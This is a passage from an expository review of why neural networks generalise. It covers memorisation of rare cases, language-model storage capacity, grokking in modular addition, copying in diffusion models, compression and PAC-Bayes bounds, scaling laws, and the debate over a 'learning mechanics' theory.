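The learning coefficient also avoids an objection to flatness from the previous section. For the model that predicts a × b × x, the settings a = b = 2 and a = 20, b = 0.2 make the same predictions, so a measure of generalisation should treat them the same. Their curvature is very different, but their λ is the same. The forum post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* introduces the theory by arguing that broad basins in the loss don't fully explain generalisation.

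In 2023, Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed estimating λ around a trained network by taking a random walk through nearby parameter settings and measuring how much the loss rises. Their estimates were accurate for deep linear networks, for which the true value is known, and they also applied the method to image classifiers and language models. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues later tracked λ while training small transformers and found that changes in λ marked stages in what the networks learned.

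These measurements show how complex a trained network is in Watanabe's sense, but they don't show that gradient descent found it because of its volume. The formulas describe a Bayesian learner as the number of examples approaches infinity. A network with more parameters than examples may be far from that limit, and gradient descent doesn't sample from a Bayesian posterior.

### Does SGD choose functions by their volume?

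In 2021, Mingard and colleagues trained networks many times and counted how often SGD ended at each function. These frequencies correlated closely with the estimated probability of drawing each function at random from those that fit the data. However, Peleg and Hein object that the estimates rely on an approximation that requires infinitely wide networks. SGD could also have a consistent advantage despite the strong correlation, because two methods can rank functions in nearly the same order and still differ in average accuracy.

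Other researchers have estimated the volume around particular trained networks. Small differences in flatness can change this volume enormously. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a minimum twice as flat along each of N parameters has 2ᴺ times the volume, which is a factor of about 10³⁰¹⁰ for 10,000 parameters. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) found smaller volumes around networks deliberately trained to generalise badly ("poisoned" networks) than around normal ones.

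This fits the volume hypothesis, but the volume around one network isn't the total volume of all networks that generalise equally well. Solutions of one type can fill a large total volume even if each one is sharp, provided there are enough of them. The poisoned networks also show that gradient descent can reach a small-volume region if the training objective leads there.

Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem implies that, with p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 50,000 examples, networks with more than 5 per cent test error will almost always make up less than one part in 10¹³⁰ of the volume that fits the data. An optimiser would have to be very strongly biased towards these networks to find them often. But Peleg and Hein's results show that SGD can be strongly biased towards networks that are better than typical ones, so volume alone doesn't determine which networks it finds.

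A more direct test would measure the share of starting points from which SGD reaches each kind of solution, and compare it with that kind's share of the volume that fits the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* proposes measuring the share of starting points. If the two shares matched, volume would be enough to explain which solutions SGD finds. If SGD reached networks that generalise better more often than their volume implied, the difference would measure how much the optimiser contributes.

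## When does a network memorise examples, and when does it learn a rule?

A preference for simple functions helps a network find patterns that many training cases share, but some cases share no pattern with any other. Suppose a hospital has one record of a patient with a rare combination of symptoms, and no other record helps to predict her diagnosis. A network can fit that record only by memorising it. Classical statisticians would have called this overfitting, but large networks usually do it, as they did with Zhang and colleagues' random labels. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorising such cases can be necessary for accurate predictions.

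### Why one record can be worth memorising

Feldman assumes that cases fall into many subgroups, most of them rare, a pattern known as a long tail. He also assumes that, for some subgroups, a learner can't predict the outcome until it has seen a member. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records, and most patients belong to common subgroups, 10 per cent to uncommon ones and another 10 per cent to very rare ones.

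| | Uncommon | Very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subgroups | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Subgroups with exactly one record | 368 | 990 |
| New patients from those subgroups | 3.7% | 0.1% |

By memorising the 368 records from uncommon subgroups, the network can diagnose another 3.7 per cent of new patients. The 990 records from very rare subgroups are almost useless, because so few similar patients will ever arrive. But nothing in a single record shows how common its subgroup is, so the network has to memorise all 1,358 to get the benefit of the useful ones. (About 14 per cent of new patients belong to subgroups with no records at all, and memorising doesn't help them.)

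Feldman proves that each one-of-a-kind record a learner gets wrong raises its expected error above the lowest possible by at least

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where n is the number of records and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. This is the average frequency of the subgroups that have exactly one record. In Feldman's own example, there are 50,000 records and 50,000 subgroups, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the records are then the only ones from their subgroup. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible, which is about 15 per cent.

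In Reichenbach's terms, the network is using a reference class with one member, as the judge did with Shonubi's last trip. This works well if members of a subgroup nearly always have the same outcome. If 98 per cent of them do, copying the one recorded outcome is right for a new member 96 per cent of the time. If only 60 per cent do, it is right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The argument therefore applies much better to labelling photographs than to predicting heart attacks or evictions. Feldman allows for this by treating a failure to fit a record as less harmful when its label is less likely to be correct. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), adds that memorising can make predictions worse when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

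### Finding the memorised examples

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on image classifiers. Its memorisation score for an example is the probability that a network classifies the example correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the probability after training without that example. If the two probabilities are 98 and 10 per cent, the score is 0.88. A typical photograph of a bee scores close to zero, because the network can learn to recognise it from the other photographs of bees.

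Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, each on a random 70 per cent of the training images. Each image was missing from about 30 per cent of the training sets, so they could compute a score for every image from the same set of networks.

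On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them all reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images reduced it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest, but the memorised images included mislabelled and ambiguous ones, which a classical statistician would have wanted to remove.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for cases where a memorised training image made the network at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. The pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these depended on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most about 2 per cent of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. Accuracy on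 the 888 test images fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

Some of these pairs were near duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, so the way the images were collected exaggerated the benefit of memorising. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those showed similar-looking objects in separate photographs.

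Most of the memorising also happened before the last layer. When Feldman and Zhang kept the earlier layers of a fully trained network and retrained only the last one, only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained everything. The earlier layers had already placed the odd images close to ordinary members of their class. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can also combine what they memorised from several rare examples to handle a new case.

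If Feldman is right, preventing a network from memorising should make it less accurate. Differential privacy prevents memorising by limiting how much any single record can affect the trained model. Feldman cites results in which training this way lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits, and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on photographed house numbers. Not all of this loss need come from rare cases, because private training may also weaken what a network learns from common ones. Still, the theory implies that accuracy will fall most for people from small groups, because predictions about them are more likely to depend on a single record.

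### How much a language model can memorise

Labels take far less space to store than text. Specifying one of 100 classes takes 6.6 bits, so all 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-100 take about 332,000 bits, which a network with millions of parameters can easily store.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit of memorisation by training small language models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. The sequences had no pattern to learn, so a model could predict one better than chance only by memorising it. The models memorised at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. One with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete sequences. Storing each parameter with twice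 as many digits raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Real text contains patterns too, so Morris and colleagues had to separate memorising a text from learning its patterns. A model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" correctly may have memorised the answer or worked it out. Morris and colleagues counted a text as memorised only to the extent that the model predicted it better than a reference model trained on much more data. The models memorised small datasets, and their loss on new text started to fall only once the training data exceeded their capacity. They suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to store what the texts have in common. With enough data, the models completed passages from their training text no more often than passages they had never seen.

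Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, such a model would have room for about one bit per 500 tokens, so it can't have memorised most of its training text. But one bit per 500 tokens is an average, and the experiments used text without duplicates, so a large model may still memorise passages that occur many times.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter isn't a general constant, because capacity evidently depends on what the model has to memorise and how it is trained. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for facts that a model had seen 1,000 times, but only 0.7 after compressing each parameter to four bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits as the usual range, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits on random labels.

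### A rule that fills the empty cells

A network can stop memorising for reasons other than a lack of capacity. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks could fit their training data perfectly, do badly on new cases for a long time, and then suddenly start getting new cases right. They called this grokking.

Addition modulo 113 is the best-understood example. The sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The numbers 0 to 112 form 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these pairs, about 3,800. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 6 comes after 5.

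The other 8,900 or so pairs were left out of training. Copying the answer from a training pair with the same first number would always be wrong for these, because pairs that differ only in their second number have different sums. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent.

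Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule from the trained weights. The first step places each number on a circle. A number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

For each possible answer c, the last step computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c. Sums past 113 work too, because they go round the circle again.

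One circle would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores 1.4.

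To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they kept those frequencies and removed almost everything else, its loss fell by 70 per cent. The account therefore explains nearly everything the network does, and such complete explanations are rare for neural networks. Other networks may learn a different rule for the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two known rules, the Clock and the Pizza, and notes that how training produces them is still hard to interpret.

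### Why the rule appears so late

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they went back to earlier stages of training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did using only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them.

| Passes through the data | Loss on new pairs | Loss using only the five frequencies | Training loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|
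| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network first memorised the training pairs. It then built the rule gradually over thousands of passes, while its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised solution was still adding noise to the answers, which masked the rule. Accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly when training removed the memorised solution.

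Weight decay seems to drive both later stages. Memorising takes extra weight for every training pair, while the rule takes the same amount however many pairs there are. Suppose memorising a pair adds 1 to the sum of the squared weights, and the rule adds 2,000 in total. With 3,800 training pairs, the rule adds less than memorising would, so weight decay slowly shifts the network towards the rule. With 1,000 pairs, memorising adds less. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, less weight decay made the delay longer, and without weight decay or some other regularisation the networks never learned the rule. With enough training pairs, there was no delay at all.

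Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 as a competition between two circuits (parts of the network that each do a job), one more efficient than the other. Their theory predicts that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if training continues on far fewer examples (ungrokking), and that a network near the tipping point should learn the rule only partly (semi-grokking). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that experiments confirmed both predictions. These results strongly support the theory because it came before the observations.

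But weight decay can't fully explain grokking. The same review reports that Ziming Liu and colleagues could produce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of the starting weights. Vimal Thilak and colleagues argued in 2022 that grokking can happen without explicit regularisation, through an instability in the optimiser that may have a similar effect. These accounts are compatible if large starting weights make memorising easy and some later pressure towards smaller weights undoes the memorising. Another early suggestion, that SGD moves at random among solutions until it reaches one that generalises, fits less well with the steady progress in the table.

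Litman and Guo describe grokking as the true pattern moving from the reservoir into the signal channel as the kernel changes. But this explanation has the same problem as their account of benign overfitting, because a network that already fits its training pairs has almost no error left in the reservoir. They also report that their rule for skipping inconsistent updates makes grokking five times faster.

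There is little evidence about larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that grokking occurs outside arithmetic, but still presents it as a controlled setting for testing methods. Morris and colleagues write that "grokking" begins when a language model's capacity fills up, but they compare models trained on datasets of different sizes rather than following one model as it improves late in training. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use many more circuits for harder tasks. They also could not predict when the sudden improvement would come, because they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track.

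### Faces that belong to nobody

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. They can generate new images by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would produce only copies of its training images.

To see why, suppose images have one pixel, and the two training images have brightness 0 and 10. The best estimate of the original image is an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy value. For a noisy value of 6, that average is 5.25 if the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and almost exactly 10 if the standard deviation is 1. The noise shrinks as generation proceeds, so the process ends at a training image.

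Noise can turn a training image into any possible image, so the minimum of a diffusion model's training loss determines its output for every input, whereas a classifier with zero training error can still predict anything for a new case. At that minimum, the diffusion model only reproduces its training images, so it can produce new faces only if something keeps it from reaching the minimum.

Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that, with enough training photographs, the image a diffusion model generates hardly depends on which photographs it was trained on. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), they trained two networks on separate sets of photographs. When the sets were small, each network reproduced its own training images. When the sets were large enough, the two networks turned the same starting noise into nearly the same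 face, which was in neither set.

Such agreement is strong evidence against copying, since the networks shared no training photographs. It doesn't prove that the faces are typical of real people, because two networks with the same design could make the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to the networks' tendency to build images from wave-like patterns that adapt to edges and smooth areas. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of this tendency in convolutional networks, but transformers didn't appear to have it.

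### Mosaics of local patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explained the new images by two limits of convolutional networks, which process small patches and use the same weights at every position. The best such a network can do is compare each patch of the noisy image with patches from anywhere in the training images. One corner of the image may then come to resemble a patch from one photograph, while the next corner comes to resemble a patch from another.

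The result is a mosaic whose neighbouring pieces fit together. With 1,000 candidate patches for each of 16 regions, there would be 10⁴⁸ combinations. Most of these wouldn't fit together, but the number that do still grows exponentially with the number of regions. The method can therefore produce new images from familiar parts, as in Cagnetta and colleagues' hierarchical model, but because it uses only local patches, it can't ensure that a coat has two sleeves.

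Kamb and Ganguli can calculate these mosaics directly from the training images, without training a network, after fitting one quantity that changes over the course of generation. When they compared the mosaics with images from trained networks, the median r², the share of the variation that the theory accounts for, was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and the CelebA collection of celebrity faces. Few theories of deep learning predict individual outputs this well. However, the networks were purely convolutional, whereas many image generators also have attention layers that connect distant parts of a picture.

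### Generalising first and memorising later

Even a network that can copy its training images may take a long time to start copying them. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs from CelebA. They counted a generated face as a copy if it was at least three times closer to one training photograph than to any other.

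For a network with 4 million parameters, the quality of the faces stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs there were. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per photograph, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and 2.5 million for 8,192, so a larger collection leaves much more time to stop training before the copying starts. The delay grew in the same way when every step used the whole collection, which suggests that it doesn't happen because the network sees each photograph less often when there are more of them.

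Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn the broad shape of a function before its fine detail. The function that minimises the training loss has a broad part, nearly the same for any large set of faces, and sharp irregularities around each training photograph. In a simplified network with a fixed first layer, the researchers derived the speeds at which the network learns each part. The number of photographs doesn't affect the speeds for the broad part, but doubling it halves the speeds for the irregularities. If the collection is large enough for the size of the network, the network can't represent the irregularities and never copies the photographs, however long it trains.

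The experiments used networks with 1 to 16 million parameters. Wider networks generalised sooner and also started copying sooner. Much larger generators, including Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, are known to reproduce some of their training images, so the delay doesn't prevent all copying in practice.

### What carries over to language models

The addition network memorised answers before it learned the rule, whereas the face generators produced new faces before they started copying training examples. Stopping training early therefore keeps the generators from copying, but it would have left the addition network with only memorised answers. In both cases, the network first learned whatever gradient descent could fit fastest. For faces this was the broad pattern, and for addition it was a set of separate answers, because neighbouring pairs have nothing useful in common. Later learning depended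 on the objective. Weight decay favoured the rule for addition, but copying gave the face generators their lowest training loss.

More examples helped in both cases because memorising each additional example takes more weight or more time, while learning a shared pattern takes about the same amount however many examples there are. That probably holds for language models too, and Morris and colleagues' results on capacity are consistent with it. The details are less likely to carry over. Language models usually see most of their text only a few times, whereas the addition network saw every training pair thousands of times. Language models are also transformers, which connect words far apart, so the explanation based on local patches doesn't apply directly. Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that language and diffusion models have arguably made deep learning more mysterious than one or two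 decades ago.

Language models also have to learn rules and isolated facts from the same text. A rule for addition covers sums that nobody has written down, but no rule gives an obscure person's date of birth, so a model may need to memorise it, perhaps from a single document. Ruis and colleagues' results on mathematical and factual questions fit this distinction. A model's capacity in bits per parameter doesn't show whether a given answer came from memorisation or from a rule.

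## How much of generalisation can theory explain or predict today?

A hospital that uses a trained network may want a guarantee that the network's error on new patients will stay below some limit. A developer deciding how much data to collect wants to predict the error before training. Neither needs to know why the network works. Testing any network on 1,000 new patients gives a tight guarantee, and a curve fitted to earlier training runs can give a good forecast even if nobody can explain the curve's shape. Theorists have made progress with guarantees and forecasts, but it is less clear how much of this progress explains why networks generalise.

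### Guarantees from short descriptions

The classical bounds fail for large networks partly because they treat every setting of the parameters alike. An old alternative gives each possible network a weight before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every network then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

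where P is the network's weight and n is the number of examples. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that equal weights give the textbook bound, while a network that fits the data and had a large weight to begin with gets a lower limit.

The weights can be based on description length, so that a network that takes b bits to describe gets a weight of about 2⁻ᵇ. Then ln(1/P) is about 0.69b, and the limit on the gap depends on the description length divided by the number of examples. The table gives this limit for 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence. Its first row is for the small Inception network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, with all 1.6 million parameters stored in full.

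| Length of the network's description | Limit on the gap between training and test error |
|---|---|
| 52.8 million bits | 1,913 percentage points |
| 1 million bits | 263 percentage points |
| 100,000 bits | 83 percentage points |
| 10,000 bits | 26 percentage points |
| 2,000 bits | 12 percentage points |

To use the formula, a researcher trains a network, compresses it, counts the bits and measures the compressed version's training error. A limit of 10 points requires extreme compression, to a description of about 1,400 bits, or one bit for every 1,200 parameters.

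Unlike the VC dimension, this formula distinguishes true labels from random ones. If a network fits random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, describing it almost always takes at least 166,000 bits, because anyone with the photographs could use the description to recover the labels. The limit is then at least 107 points.

David McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They save bits by describing a range of good networks instead of a single one. If a parameter has 1,024 possible values, specifying one of them takes 10 bits. If 64 of the values work equally well, narrowing the choice to those 64 takes only 4 bits. In the formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces ln(1/P). It measures how far the chosen distribution of networks is from the original weighting of the networks.

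In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to obtain a non-vacuous bound for networks trained on handwritten digits, but their bound for a noisy version of the data was vacuous. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues later bounded the error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is in a realistic range, since a different model, Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network, misclassified about 14 per cent of the test images without regularisation.

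### Bounds for language models

The formula is harder to apply to language models because it assumes independent examples, and the tokens in a document depend on each other. Lotfi and colleagues first treated whole documents as the examples. But modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so a useful bound required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined its performance.

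They then kept every context in the training text and instead bounded how much the loss would change if the next token were drawn afresh from the true distribution. This makes each token count as an example. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) improved this bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. The main term now grows in proportion to the description length per token instead of its square root. At 0.1 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), this reduces the relevant factor from 0.22 to 0.1.

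The paper's rough example assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter after compression. The upper limit on the generalisation gap is then about 1.8 nats, and the training loss is about 2 nats.

| | Average loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2 nats | 13.5% |
| Guaranteed limit | 3.8 nats | 2.2% |
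| Random guessing | 10.8 nats | 0.002% |

The guarantee is far better than guessing but still very loose, because a model trained only a few times on the same text has a generalisation gap that is tiny compared with its loss. The bound improves with scale. Finzi and colleagues compared Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters at points in training where they had the same ratio of parameters to tokens. The larger models' losses varied less from token to token, and compression damaged these models less.

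The guarantee also applies only to new continuations of contexts already in the training text, whereas a user's question is usually a new context. In the terms of the first section, the guarantee limits the error only in the filled cells.

### Li and Xu's pointwise bound

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, bound the error of each trained network using the features it has learned, without compressing its weights. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and with some simplification, the gap between test and training loss is at most

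√[(1/n) Σ (inputs + outputs of the layer) × (effective dimension of the layer's inputs)],

where the sum runs over the layers. The effective dimension is the number of directions in which a layer's inputs vary appreciably from case to case. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, but its inputs vary in only ten directions. It contributes 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 to the sum, although it has a million parameters. With 50,000 examples and no other layers, the limit is 0.63, compared with 4.5 if we use the number of parameters instead.

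In experiments, the sum often fell as networks grew, because the larger networks concentrated their features in fewer directions. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective dimension close to zero. These results match the observation that larger networks can generalise better, which bounds based on parameter counts can't explain. However, the theorem covers only fully connected networks, so it doesn't apply to the ResNet.

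The unconditional version of the theorem also depends on how the features vary in the whole population, which nobody can observe. Li and Xu prove another version that needs only the training data, provided that the important directions in the training data match those in the population. They call checking this condition a substantive open problem. The condition could fail because a network may represent its training cases using only ten directions while new cases still vary in others.

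### Do these bounds remove the mystery?

Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that theorists already had the tools to explain how large networks generalise. Its main idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference among solutions that doesn't rule any of them out. For example, a statistician can allow polynomials of degree 150 but penalise high-degree terms more heavily, whereas allowing only degree two would be a hard bias. If the penalty doubles with each degree, a coefficient on the tenth-degree term is penalised 512 times as heavily as the same coefficient on the first-degree term. The penalised polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, but can also fit pure noise exactly.

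Wilson also describes a Gaussian process that reproduces Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels. These examples show that we can infer little about how a model will handle structured data from its ability to memorise noise, and that this isn't unique to neural networks.

But the statistician chose the penalty that pushes the polynomial towards simple curves, whereas ordinary network training has no explicit penalty on description length. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to a smaller total size after training than smaller networks do, and he calls the reason a "fascinating open question". He suspects that compressible solutions take up a greater share of the parameter space in larger networks. The experiments with randomly drawn networks gave mixed support for that idea.

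A bound computed after training doesn't explain why the network has a short description. Simon and colleagues accept that compression is probably part of the answer, but say that theorists still have to show how the architecture and the training process produce it. The bound also gives a worse guarantee than an ordinary test set, so its main value must be as an explanation. It identifies a property that is enough for a network to generalise, which a test set can't do.

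A network can predict well without having a short description, though, as Feldman's example of rare subgroups shows. About 17 per cent of his 50,000 records are the only ones from their subgroup. If these records' labels are unpredictable and there are ten classes, storing the labels takes about 28,000 bits. Suppose everything else the network has learned takes 2,000 bits.

| | Limit from the formula | Expected error in Feldman's example |
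|---|---|---|
| Memorises the one-off records | 46% | about 15% |
| Ignores them | 27% | about 22% |

The formula gives the smaller limit to the network with the higher error. Both limits are correct, but anyone who used them to choose a network would pick the worse one. Compression can therefore explain why a network generalises from shared patterns, but it doesn't account for the benefit of memorising rare cases.

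### Forecasting test error from a kernel

For networks whose kernel stays fixed, theorists can calculate the expected test error for a given task. The kernel and the distribution of cases determine a list of patterns, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that measures how readily the network learns it. For noiseless outcomes and n training examples, one first finds the number κ for which

Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ) = n.

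The trained network then captures, on average, a share λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of pattern i. Suppose there are ten broad patterns with an eigenvalue of 1, a thousand fine ones with an eigenvalue of 0.01, and 100 examples. Then κ is 0.1, and the network captures 91 per cent of each broad pattern but 9 per cent of each fine one.

The expected squared error for a pattern, relative to its variance, is (1 − share)² times n/(n − the sum of all the squared shares), where the last factor is 1.2 here. If the outcome follows one of the broad patterns, the error is about 1 per cent of the outcome's variance. If it follows a fine one, the error is 99 per cent, so the network has learned almost nothing useful. With the same network and the same amount of data, the expected error varies greatly with the task, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires.

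According to Simon and colleagues, fixed-kernel forecasts are accurate for networks in the lazy regime. They also account for double descent and for some of the regular patterns in how error falls with more data. But Lavie and colleagues note that real networks often operate far from this regime. A network that learns features changes its eigenvalues during training and can turn a fine pattern into a broad one, so the forecast tends to overestimate how many examples the network needs. Theorists have solved some special cases with feature learning, but they have no general method.

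### Scaling laws

Developers of language models forecast loss in a more empirical way. They train models of various sizes and fit a curve, called a scaling law. In the version that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law, the loss is

E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. The experimenters estimate all the constants from the training runs.

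If both exponents are 0.35, ten times as much text cuts the last term by 55 per cent, and cutting it by 90 per cent takes about 720 times as much text. The amount of computation is roughly 6ND, so a developer can work out how to divide a computing budget between parameters and text. If the exponents are similar, a developer with 100 times as much computation should use about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text.

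These scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude, which makes them some of the most successful quantitative predictions in deep learning. But nobody knows why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponents. Proposed explanations include the intrinsic dimension of the data and a regular spread, from common to rare, in the skills needed to predict text. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings. They compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits before physicists could explain them.

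A scaling law also doesn't predict individual answers. A fall in the average loss from 2.00 to 1.99 nats could mean that every token became slightly easier to predict, or that the loss on one token in a hundred fell by a whole nat. A company can therefore forecast the loss of its next model quite accurately without knowing which questions that model will get right that the previous one got wrong.

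### Why fresh data changes the question

The image classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were trained on the same photographs many times, so a low training error could reflect memorisation. But when a language model is trained on each document only once, its loss on a document just before training on it is a loss on new text. The average of these losses is therefore close to the test loss, unless the training text contains many duplicates. Developers who run short of text repeat it, and the gap between training and test loss can then grow.

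The small gap between training and test loss is easy to explain for such models, but it is only a small part of generalisation. A model that predicts every token from its overall frequency also has almost no gap, yet it can't answer a question. We still need to know why training finds a function that gives low loss in contexts that have never occurred before. Scaling laws describe how fast that loss falls, but not what the model has learned.

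It is even harder to explain why a function learned by predicting text carries over to new tasks. Doing well on more text from the same source doesn't guarantee that it will. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, a forum review of Simon and colleagues' paper, points out that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. But it isn't clear how to calculate that similarity in advance, given only a way of scoring answers to each task. Ruis and colleagues found a clue, which is that models rely on documents showing general methods, but they found it by tracing the influence of documents on a model that had already been trained.

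### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. They expect it to resemble physics, predicting average quantities accurately rather than giving guarantees for the worst case. They cite as evidence simplified networks that can be solved exactly, the behaviour of infinitely large networks, and empirical regularities such as scaling laws and the edge of stability.

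Simon and colleagues also cite similarities between networks with different designs. Given the same starting noise, convolutional image generators and transformers can produce nearly identical images. This goes further than Kadkhodaie and colleagues' result, which was for two networks with the same design. If many designs learn nearly the same function, the explanation is probably something they share, such as the data. However, Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how widely such agreement holds, and that the apparent similarity of networks' internal features depends on how researchers measure it.

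The clearest practical success is maximal update parametrisation, or μP. With a standard set-up, the best step size for training shrinks as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at each size. Greg Yang and colleagues studied infinitely wide networks and worked out how to rescale the starting weights and step sizes so that the best setting stays nearly the same at every width. Developers can then find it on a small model and use it on a large one. This saves a lot of computation, but μP is mainly a result about how to train networks and doesn't explain why they generalise.

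*Quick Paper Review* praises Simon and colleagues for setting out their case clearly but isn't convinced by it. Its author thinks learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena that were already known. He accepts μP as an exception, but says one could also derive it from experiments or simple toy models. He also objects to the programme's modest aims, because it doesn't try to find out which algorithm any particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues see that as the job of mechanistic interpretability, which takes trained networks apart, as Nanda and colleagues did with one trained on modular addition. In reply to sceptics in general, Simon and colleagues say that a theory of one part of training can be useful long before anyone has a theory of a whole language model.

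*The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, by the same author, discusses the failure of uniform convergence. It says an explanation of generalisation must depend on both the training algorithm and the data, and must separate the simple overall shape of what a network learns from the tiny irregularities around its training examples. He writes that no such result exists, almost a decade after Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A commenter recommends Wilson's paper in reply. Wilson's bounds depend on the data, through the trained network, and some are tight enough to be useful. But they don't derive the network's simplicity from the training algorithm, so they don't meet all of these requirements.

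A few days later, the sceptic partly changed his mind after reading more about infinitely wide networks that learn features. He had credited μP to one brilliant researcher, but now credited it to a research tradition with accumulated results and predictions that experiments had confirmed. He still considered it far from established that theory can explain why overparameterised networks trained with SGD generalise, or which features they will learn.

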